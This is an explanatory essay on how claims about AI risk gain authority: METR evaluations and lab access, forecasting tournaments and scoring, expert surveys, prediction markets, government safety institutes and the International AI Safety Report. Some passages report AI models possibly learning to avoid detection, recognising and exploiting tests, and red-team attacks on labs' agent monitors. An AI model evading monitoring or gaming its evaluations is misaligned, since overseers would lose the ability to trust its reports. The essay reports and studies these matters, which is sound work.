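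Models look less capable in data from real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's graph with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. He estimates that the best models in September should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. By his calculation, OpenAI's internal data put it at about 12 minutes and Google's at about nine. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a separate index of AI ability, so it is not a METR measurement. He acknowledges that the index may be the wrong one and that some real tasks may be impossible. Those problems could explain part of the gap, but it would be surprising if they explained a factor of more than 100.

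METR's own research supports this. It asked software maintainers to review code written by AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of it, according to METR's *Notes*. So the graph is decent evidence that models are improving fast at tasks with a clear right answer, but much weaker evidence about when they will be able to take over a job, which is the use of the graph that most alarms people.

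### A perfect score and a late disclosure

In ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, models get no instructions and must figure out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so which model ranks first depends on the setup used.

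Both of Astra's scores are legitimate. The standard setup is the fairer way to compare models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The adapted setup matters more for judging danger, because anyone who wants to use a model for something difficult will connect it as well as they can. The "100%" score becomes misleading when people repeat it without describing the setup.

Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, but did not disclose until December that OpenAI had paid for it. That month, OpenAI announced a record score on the test for its o3 model. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was funding the project. Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have been more open. None of this shows that the score was wrong, but many people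 had believed it because they thought the test was independent of the companies whose models it measured.

### Access, payment and the right to publish

METR has stricter rules about money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier labs. It charges nothing for its evaluations. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it has a small contract with the EU's AI Office. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

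METR does use large amounts of free computing credit from the labs, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. People also move between METR and the labs, and the time horizon paper had at least one author who was at Anthropic by the time it came out. These ties are weaker than a fee would be. METR depends more on access, because a lab can refuse to let it see an unreleased model or set conditions for doing so, and these conditions have varied.

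| Evaluation by METR | What METR could use | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek and Qwen models, June 2025 | Models already available to the public | The companies had no part in it |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The unreleased model, a version without safeguards, its raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the post and could block conclusions that relied on secret information |
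| Research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Internal evidence about how far AI speeds up research | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could say that it had |

METR worked under the same kind of confidentiality agreement when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI in November 2025. In the Sol report, METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone, and that both sides understood the review to be about trade secrets. But it warned that the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight". The warning matters because OpenAI had the legal power to block conclusions, and only an informal understanding limited how it used that power.

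Secrecy also limits discussion inside METR. The organization sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which company's model they are testing, and they use a codename for it. This protects the labs' secrets but leaves fewer colleagues able to spot a mistake before publication.

There is some evidence that METR will criticize companies that can deny it access. In May 2026 METR wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic still let METR examine that subject more closely in the autumn.

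That closer look produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions, including its estimate that AI was roughly doubling the pace of progress. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the withheld evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

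Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the conclusion still led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.) These readers relied on METR's reputation because they could not see the best evidence. METR's record makes that reasonable up to a point, but a second opinion is most useful when the evidence is ambiguous, and nobody outside the two organisations could give one. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. Anthropic's reason is serious if speeding up its competitors would be dangerous, but a company that simply wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason.

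### Proposals for independent audits

METR now wants to examine companies as well as models. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that reviewers study incidents inside a lab and ask whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. They would also assess whether the lab's own AI agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the lab's research.

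The Sol report explains why this is needed. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught Sol misbehaving, but pointed out that a later model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. Testing a model before its release can't rule that out, because the tester would also need to see how the company trains and monitors its models. METR has already done some of this work. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

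All of this still needs the companies' consent. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, said a larger role would depend partly on whether labs would give enough access, whether governments wanted outside auditors or preferred to do the work themselves, and whether METR could hire the necessary people without neglecting its research.

Financial auditing offers a partial model. A public company pays its own auditor, which is a worse arrangement than METR's, but the law requires the audit and bars the company from withholding its accounts from the auditor. Under similar laws, an AI auditor would not have to worry about losing access after a critical report. It would still have to keep some secrets, since details of a dangerous ability or an unfixed weakness could help an attacker. It would therefore also need the right METR obtained from Anthropic to tell the public when a conclusion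 depends on withheld evidence.

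## How forecasts and expert surveys put numbers on AI risk

An auditor can examine a model and the company behind it, but many decisions about AI depend on events that haven't happened yet. How much a government should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe depends partly on how likely one is, and no test of today's models measures that probability. People who want an estimate usually go to forecasters or expert surveys, and lately also to betting-market prices.

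### A score that rewards honesty

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events in politics, science and technology. Someone writes a question precise enough that people who disagree about AI could still agree on the answer. An example is "Will METR publish a 50% time horizon above 48 hours for any model by 30 June 2027?" "Will AI get much better soon?" would be too vague. Forecasters give probabilities, which they can revise until the question closes. When the date arrives, someone resolves the question by comparing what happened with the wording, and the site scores everyone.

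The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950 to check weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, it is

B = (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who is certain and right scores 0, one who is certain and wrong scores 1, and anyone who answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Metaculus uses a logarithmic rule, which also rewards honesty.)

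Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but reports p. With probability q it rains and she scores (1 − p)², and otherwise she scores p². Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, which depends only on what she believes. The term before it is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If she believes 70%, reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.21, while claiming to be certain gives her a worse score of 0.30.

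Some scoring rules don't have this property. If the site scored people on the distance between p and o, her honest 70% would have an expected score of 0.42. Claiming certainty would lower it to 0.30, which is a better score, so forecasters would soon learn to exaggerate.

A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, since a 70% forecast of rain may have been sensible even if the day stayed dry. The better test is whether, over hundreds of questions, the events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. That bias is a problem for governments,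 which mostly want forecasts about consequential things.

Some people consistently forecast better than others. In tournaments that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011, the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group of amateurs who kept outperforming their competitors, and he called them superforecasters. Their record covers only questions that resolved within about two years.

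### No score for extinction

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and another at 0.38%. On a simple calculation, a government that believed the first should be willing to spend about eight times as much on prevention as one that believed the second.

If humanity survives, their Brier scores are 0.0009 and 0.000014. Both look nearly perfect, and the difference between them is tiny. A forecaster who says 47% instead of 50% on an ordinary question that resolves "no" improves their score by about 33 times that difference. If humanity dies out, the scores are 0.94 and 0.99, but no one will be alive to calculate them.

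This also removes the scoring rule's incentive to be honest. The proof above assumed that the forecaster receives her score whether or not the event happens. With extinction, she receives it only if the event does not happen, so her score can only be p², which is smallest when p is zero. Someone who believes the probability is 3% would get the best score by answering 0%, though she may still answer honestly.

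No one can build up a track record on extinction by forecasting it hundreds of times, so people give forecasters authority on very long-range questions because of their record on short-range ones. A superforecaster's estimate for 2100, for example, carries weight because she did well at forecasting elections a year ahead. This trust may be justified, since habits such as checking how often similar things have happened could help with both kinds of question, but a record of forecasting elections cannot show that they help with the long-range ones.

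One substitute for waiting to see what happens is to score people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts. This rewards knowing what others think, which is only loosely related to knowing what will happen. When forecasters tried it in 2022, those who did best also gave lower estimates of extinction risk. They may have had better judgement in general, or people with typical views may find it easier to guess what others think.

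### The 2022 tournament

The estimates of 3% and 0.38% come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or catastrophic risk in general. They worked first alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's arguments. The institute paid for persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, hoping that the superforecasters and specialists would learn from each other.

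These were the median forecasts at the end. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others.

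Participants who commented on the announcement gave some ordinary reasons for the lack of agreement. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply in the written threads, by which time the reasoning was hard to remember. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of disagreements. The tournament therefore shows that months of posting comments didn't bring the two sides together, but not that they could never agree.

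The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The experts also dropped out more often (51%) than the superforecasters (19%). One commenter suspected that specialists who agree to spend months debating human extinction with strangers are more open to alarming ideas than their colleagues. Nobody has tested this, but it is a good reason not to treat the experts' 3% figure as the view of AI researchers in general.

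A more basic worry is that the number may depend on how the question is asked. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower when people were asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they were asked for a percentage. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, thought this would affect the tournament's participants much less, because superforecasters are used to small probabilities and most of the experts had already formed considered views. That is plausible, but another commenter replied that an effect of only three orders of magnitude would still turn 0.38% into 0.00038%.

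The Forecasting Research Institute later recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The estimate of AI risk that a reader accepts therefore depends largely on which forecasters they trust.

### How the forecasts of AI progress fared

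Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have now resolved, 38 of the 172 by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both the experts and the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Those forecasts earn Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84 (lower is better), while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

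The rest of the results don't support the conclusion that the experts were also right about extinction. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because both were wrong about other things, such as how quickly green hydrogen would get cheaper. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that predicted no change. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

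That last result undermines both groups' claims to authority based on their success with other questions. Superforecasters can't cite their record to show that 0.38% is about right, and experts can't cite their better guesses about AI benchmarks to show that it is too low. Progress is also a separate matter from danger, because AI could advance faster than anyone expected and still be easy to control. The benchmark results do show that skill at forecasting politics carried over poorly to forecasting AI, even over three years.

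### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks for forecasts about AI every month, since June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Twenty of the industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute found hardly any difference between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists and the other professions.

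The panel has also mostly forecast slower progress than occurred. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, while the survey was still open.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the forecasts he made as a panel member. He had been more optimistic than most but expected AI to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 94% in September. Researchers outside the panel did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have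 solved one in September 2026.

Todd found that company leaders came closer than most, though their predictions were usually somewhat early. He also rates *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario from the AI Futures Project, as one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70–90% of its pace. (The group's forecasting model uses METR's time horizons as an input, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).) But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. This matters for risk estimates because a catastrophe would be an effect of AI on the world, and forecasters have predicted effects much better than test scores.

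The superforecasters and experts used to disagree about the speed of progress, but they now largely agree, at least on that question. In spring 2026 the superforecasters expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as skilled people, in 2047, and the experts expected it in 2050. These medians assume AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought about 80% likely.

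The AGI question also raises the problem of who decides. It resolves "yes" if more than half of the panel's members agree that AGI exists. The tournament had made a similar question depend on whether a single philosopher, Nick Bostrom, affirmed that AGI existed by 2030. Such rules are reasonable when no instrument can measure the answer. But the panel's members are predicting their own future verdict, and they would score well if they all made the same mistake.

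This kind of question is also easy to misreport. In 2025 the institute announced that experts gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would, among other things, write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any software engineer. The experts had actually estimated what share of their panel would choose "rapid" as the closest description of the world in 2030. The two numbers can differ widely, just as a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election. After readers on an online forum noticed the error, the institute corrected both the announcement and its full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

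Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticizes another summary, the institute's blog post about when superforecasters expected AI to beat them on its forecasting benchmark. It argues that the post made their answers sound much more confident than the full report did. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but readers can compare the post with the report themselves.

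### When the forecaster is an AI

AI did catch up soon afterwards. Metaculus runs contests between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the best ten, so pooling forecasts helps less when many of them are poor.

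Earlier claims that AI could match superforecasters were less convincing because researchers had often tested models on questions whose answers were already known. Information about the answers can leak into such tests, as *AI forecasting in 2026* notes. The Metaculus contests avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but changed his mind after bots took half of the top ten places in another Metaculus tournament.

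It is now inexpensive to ask an excellent forecasting bot about AI risk. Its answer has the same weakness as a superforecaster's, because the bots also earned their reputation on short-term questions, and extinction is far from a traditional forecasting question. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the next task is to learn how the bots' success declines on less traditional kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chances of another.

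### Who counts as an expert

Surveys don't score anybody. Their authority comes from the people who answer, so a great deal depends on whom the organisers ask.

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published at any of six leading venues for AI research. Because of this rule, the organisers can't pick people whose views they like. Of those invited, 2,778 (15%) replied. On most versions of the question, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. The median was 10% on one version.

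Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that the organisers paid participants, and that about 95% of those who started finished. Its best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, so people with a special interest in the danger can't have produced the result.

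This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the 5% harder to take seriously as an estimate. If people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may reflect little expertise. It could be what people tend to write when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks their main value is in refuting the idea that nobody who works on AI is worried. The survey does refute that idea, and for this purpose it hardly matters whether the true figure is 5% or 1%.

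Other organisers survey different experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026) reports foreign-policy specialists' views on who will control and govern AI in 2035. They disagreed about most things, but almost all thought governments were failing to keep up. A diplomat probably knows more than a programmer about whether a treaty would hold, and less about whether a model can deceive its testers. The danger from AI depends on both, so no single profession is the obvious one to survey.

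Surveys also record what experts want, as distinct from what they know. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Their technical knowledge is relevant to that choice, but the choice also depends on how much risk a person will accept in return for the benefits, and AI researchers have no special authority on that.

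### An unfamiliar term

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with professional or academic experience of machine learning, most of them academics. About 10% of those invited took part. Field asked participants how well they knew eight terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals. For example, an AI with the goal of curing cancer and one with the goal of winning at chess would both be more likely to succeed if they avoided being switched off.

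Of those who answered, 63% had either never heard of the term or had only heard of it. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

Field attributes much of the doubt about AI risk to ignorance of the research. People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. If this reading is right, a doubter's opinion should count for less, much as a doctor's opinion of a drug would if she had never read the trials.

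The other reading is that Field tested people on one school's vocabulary and treated the result as a measure of expertise. The terms come from writing on AI safety, and people who already find the danger plausible are the most likely to read it, so their familiarity could result from their concern. Respondents also had gaps in ordinary machine learning. For example, 43% were equally unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a standard term for training a model by reducing its average error on examples. The safety researchers in the sample knew somewhat less about such topics than the others did, but nobody suggests that this gap explains their concern about AI.

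This is the fifth item on Foucault's list, the status of those who say what counts as true. Whoever writes the vocabulary test for experts partly decides which experts pass it, and therefore what "the experts" are found to believe.

Field's data fit the second reading better, though not decisively. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. 51% of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so many respondents seem to have accepted the idea without knowing its name.

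Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a summary of the problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophe. If ignorance were the main cause of doubt, the texts about the danger should have changed some minds. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. But only 87 people reached this stage, and people learn little from a few minutes' reading. A better test would teach doubters the arguments properly, teach the worried researchers the best objections, and then see who changed their minds.

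### Prices as forecasts

Prediction markets estimate probabilities without anyone having to choose the experts. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies that the event is about 20% likely. A trader who believes the true chance is 30% can buy at 20 cents and expect to make 10 cents on each contract, and her buying pushes the price up. What she knows therefore affects the price without her having to explain it or persuade anyone that she is worth listening to.

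A market like this is what Foucault called a site of veridiction. It is unusual in that the speaker's status does not affect the price, so a dollar bet by a nurse moves it as far as one bet by a professor. Such markets have a good record on elections. Prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange, came closer than opinion polls to the results of US presidential elections in 709 of 964 comparisons.

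*Prediction markets allow the powerful to buy truth*, by Rohanifar, Ahmed and Sultana, argues that prediction markets can do well under the right conditions, but that the large commercial ones often fail to meet them. News organisations, financial data services and AI chatbots now repeat prices from sites such as Polymarket as if they were neutral facts. The paper calls the process behind these numbers "prediction laundering", in which people place bets for strategic reasons and the public sees only a price, with no trace of who placed the bets or why.

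Wealth is the most obvious difficulty with prediction markets. A professor's dollar may count for no more than a nurse's, but a billionaire has far more dollars to bet, so the market replaces professional status with wealth. Limiting bets or using play money would reduce this effect but give people less reason to do careful research.

Insiders are a harder case, because they make prices more accurate. An employee who knows that a lab will release a model next week can profit by betting on it, and others can learn from the resulting price. But the profit comes from people who didn't know, and they may stop trading once they realise they are betting against insiders. An insider may also be able to influence the event, and it would be alarming if someone in charge of a safety test could make money from a bad result.

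The third objection is that prediction markets can be manipulated. A company that wanted a new AI law to look doomed could bet heavily against it, hoping that journalists would report the price and supporters would give up. Defenders of markets reply that informed traders can take the other side and collect the manipulator's money. This reply is convincing for a busy market on an event next month. There are also more informed traders than there used to be. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) writes that prediction markets have become a multi-billion-dollar industry, and that the founder of one start-up told him the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the exchange Kalshi in seven months.

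The case for prediction markets is much less convincing for the risk of extinction. Nobody would pay for a contract that pays out only after everyone is dead, so its price would be near zero whatever people believed. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 is not much better. At 4% interest, a dollar that arrives in 74 years is worth about 5.5 cents today. Unless the exchange paid interest, a trader who accepted the 3% risk given by the tournament's experts would value the contract at about 5.3 cents, and one who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% would value it at about 5.5 cents. The difference is less than a fifth of a cent. A manipulator could move the price by more than that, and nobody would have a good reason to wait until 2100 to prove him wrong.

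## How governments and international panels endorse claims about AI risk

A minister who wants to restrict an AI model has to defend the decision in public, and a betting price or one good forecaster's opinion is a weak defence. Governments have therefore begun to check claims about AI themselves. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute in November 2023, when Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. These are now the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

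The institutes' tests resemble those of private evaluators such as METR, but other officials can act on the results without repeating the work. For example, NIST has announced that CAISI will help evaluate AI that federal agencies buy, so a company could lose sales after a poor result. Government warnings also reach people who have never seen METR's graph. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told all organisations that progress in frontier models had changed the risks they face.

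Governments also have knowledge that private testers may lack. Only someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon can judge whether a model's advice on building one would work, and the law forbids these experts to share the details with an AI company. A state institute can include them in the testing.

Institutes get early access to models by agreement. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their major models before and after release, though no law required them to. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1.

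### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

The US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He made CAISI the industry's main contact in government and told it to test both American models and those of America's rivals, and to resist foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome.

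Both governments kept testing for cyber and biological risks. The main change was in which claims could get an official test. Someone who suspects that a model treats disabled applicants unfairly can still publish the evidence, but neither institute is likely to examine it. CAISI kept one question about speech, on censorship in Chinese models.

### DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known evaluation, published in September 2025, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. The Trump administration ordered the comparison, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*.

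CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American models on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. The Chinese models also cost more to use, and attackers could hijack them or get around their safeguards far more easily. DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

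In the NIST announcement, Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The scores support the first statement, at least for these models and benchmarks. The second is a "therefore" of the kind Foucault described in 1980, and test results alone can't support it, because the danger also depends on how a model is used. A shop that sorts its invoices with DeepSeek has good reason to worry about hijacking but very little to worry about the model's answers on Taiwan.

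The results of the political narratives test also depend heavily on who chose the topics. A Chinese institute could probably get the opposite result by asking about subjects on which American models tend to repeat the US government's view.

### Kimi K3

The British institute worked with CAISI on a more urgent test. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, after which nobody could recall the model. The two institutes published their results on 23 July in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They did not say who had asked for the assessment.

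Part of the study used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each one into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at cyberattacks. The top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Those models reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target, in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 never reached it.

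The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven. Ten attempts is a small sample, since a model with a 30% success rate would still succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time.

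The institutes disclosed that they ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and that no one was defending their simulated network. But they didn't name the American models, so although K3's weights and ExploitBench are both public, outsiders could repeat only K3's half of that comparison.

They also led with the finding that K3 was "significantly below" its American rivals, which became the headline. That gap is a poor measure of the danger, because the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, whereas the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal might therefore get further with K3 than with a much more capable model that refuses to help. The institutes reported the facts needed to see this, including that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks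 by itself, but left readers to put them together.

### How the International AI Safety Report is made

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a regular survey of the evidence on AI risk as a whole, which is broader than an institute's result on one model. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to invent modern AI methods and now warns about them, chaired the report. He led a team of more than 30 writers.

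Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The printed list has 29 nominating countries, including China but not the United States, where most of the leading labs are. Panel members gave only technical feedback, and the writers decided which comments to accept.

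The report deals with disagreement partly through a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. It also often sets out several possibilities, for example that AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. This is honest, but it gives a minister little idea of which outcome to plan for. The advisers include both Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI might wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that it is a "normal technology", so they may have been unable to agree on anything much more specific.

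One listed finding is that "reliable pre-deployment safety testing has become harder to conduct" because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The labs had already reported much of this, but officials can now cite a report that governments commissioned instead of relying on a company's word. The finding also weakens other official claims, because the safety institutes depend on the same kind of testing.

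The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, is the usual model for such reports, though its procedure differs a good deal from theirs.

| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | They nominate advisers, who comment on a draft | They approve the summary line by line, with the scientists present |
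| Review comments | The writers accept those they think appropriate | The authors answer each one, and the IPCC publishes the exchange |
| Expressing doubt | Mostly ordinary prose, with some outside forecasts | Fixed terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% |
| Pace | About once a year | A full set of reports every five to seven years |

The IPCC's line-by-line approval lets an oil-producing state fight over a sentence for hours, but that state cannot easily disown the summary afterwards. The AI report's writers have more freedom, and governments can more easily ignore what they write. An AI report on the IPCC's schedule would also be far out of date before governments had approved it. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By May METR had published an 80% time horizon of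 just over three hours.

### A discovery nobody outside can check

On 2 December 2026 the US government endorsed a claim with hardly any public evidence. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their switch to new encryption. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

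Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

Secure websites mostly rely on RSA or elliptic curves, two families of methods that make it very hard to work out a private key from its public key. Governments already wanted to replace both because a large quantum computer could break them. The replacements, known as post-quantum standards, use different mathematics, and the companies said the new weaknesses do not affect these standards.

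Anthropic had published four papers on that newer mathematics on 30 November, after two weeks of rumours that an AI had broken a major standard. Cryptographers could read the papers, and Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that they had concluded existing systems were safe, because the new attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe.

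No paper on the other discovery was available, so outsiders studied the wording of the NSA's guidance, which told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Those include P-256, a smaller curve that much of the internet uses. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, took the guidance as a sign of trouble with elliptic curves. He later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken.

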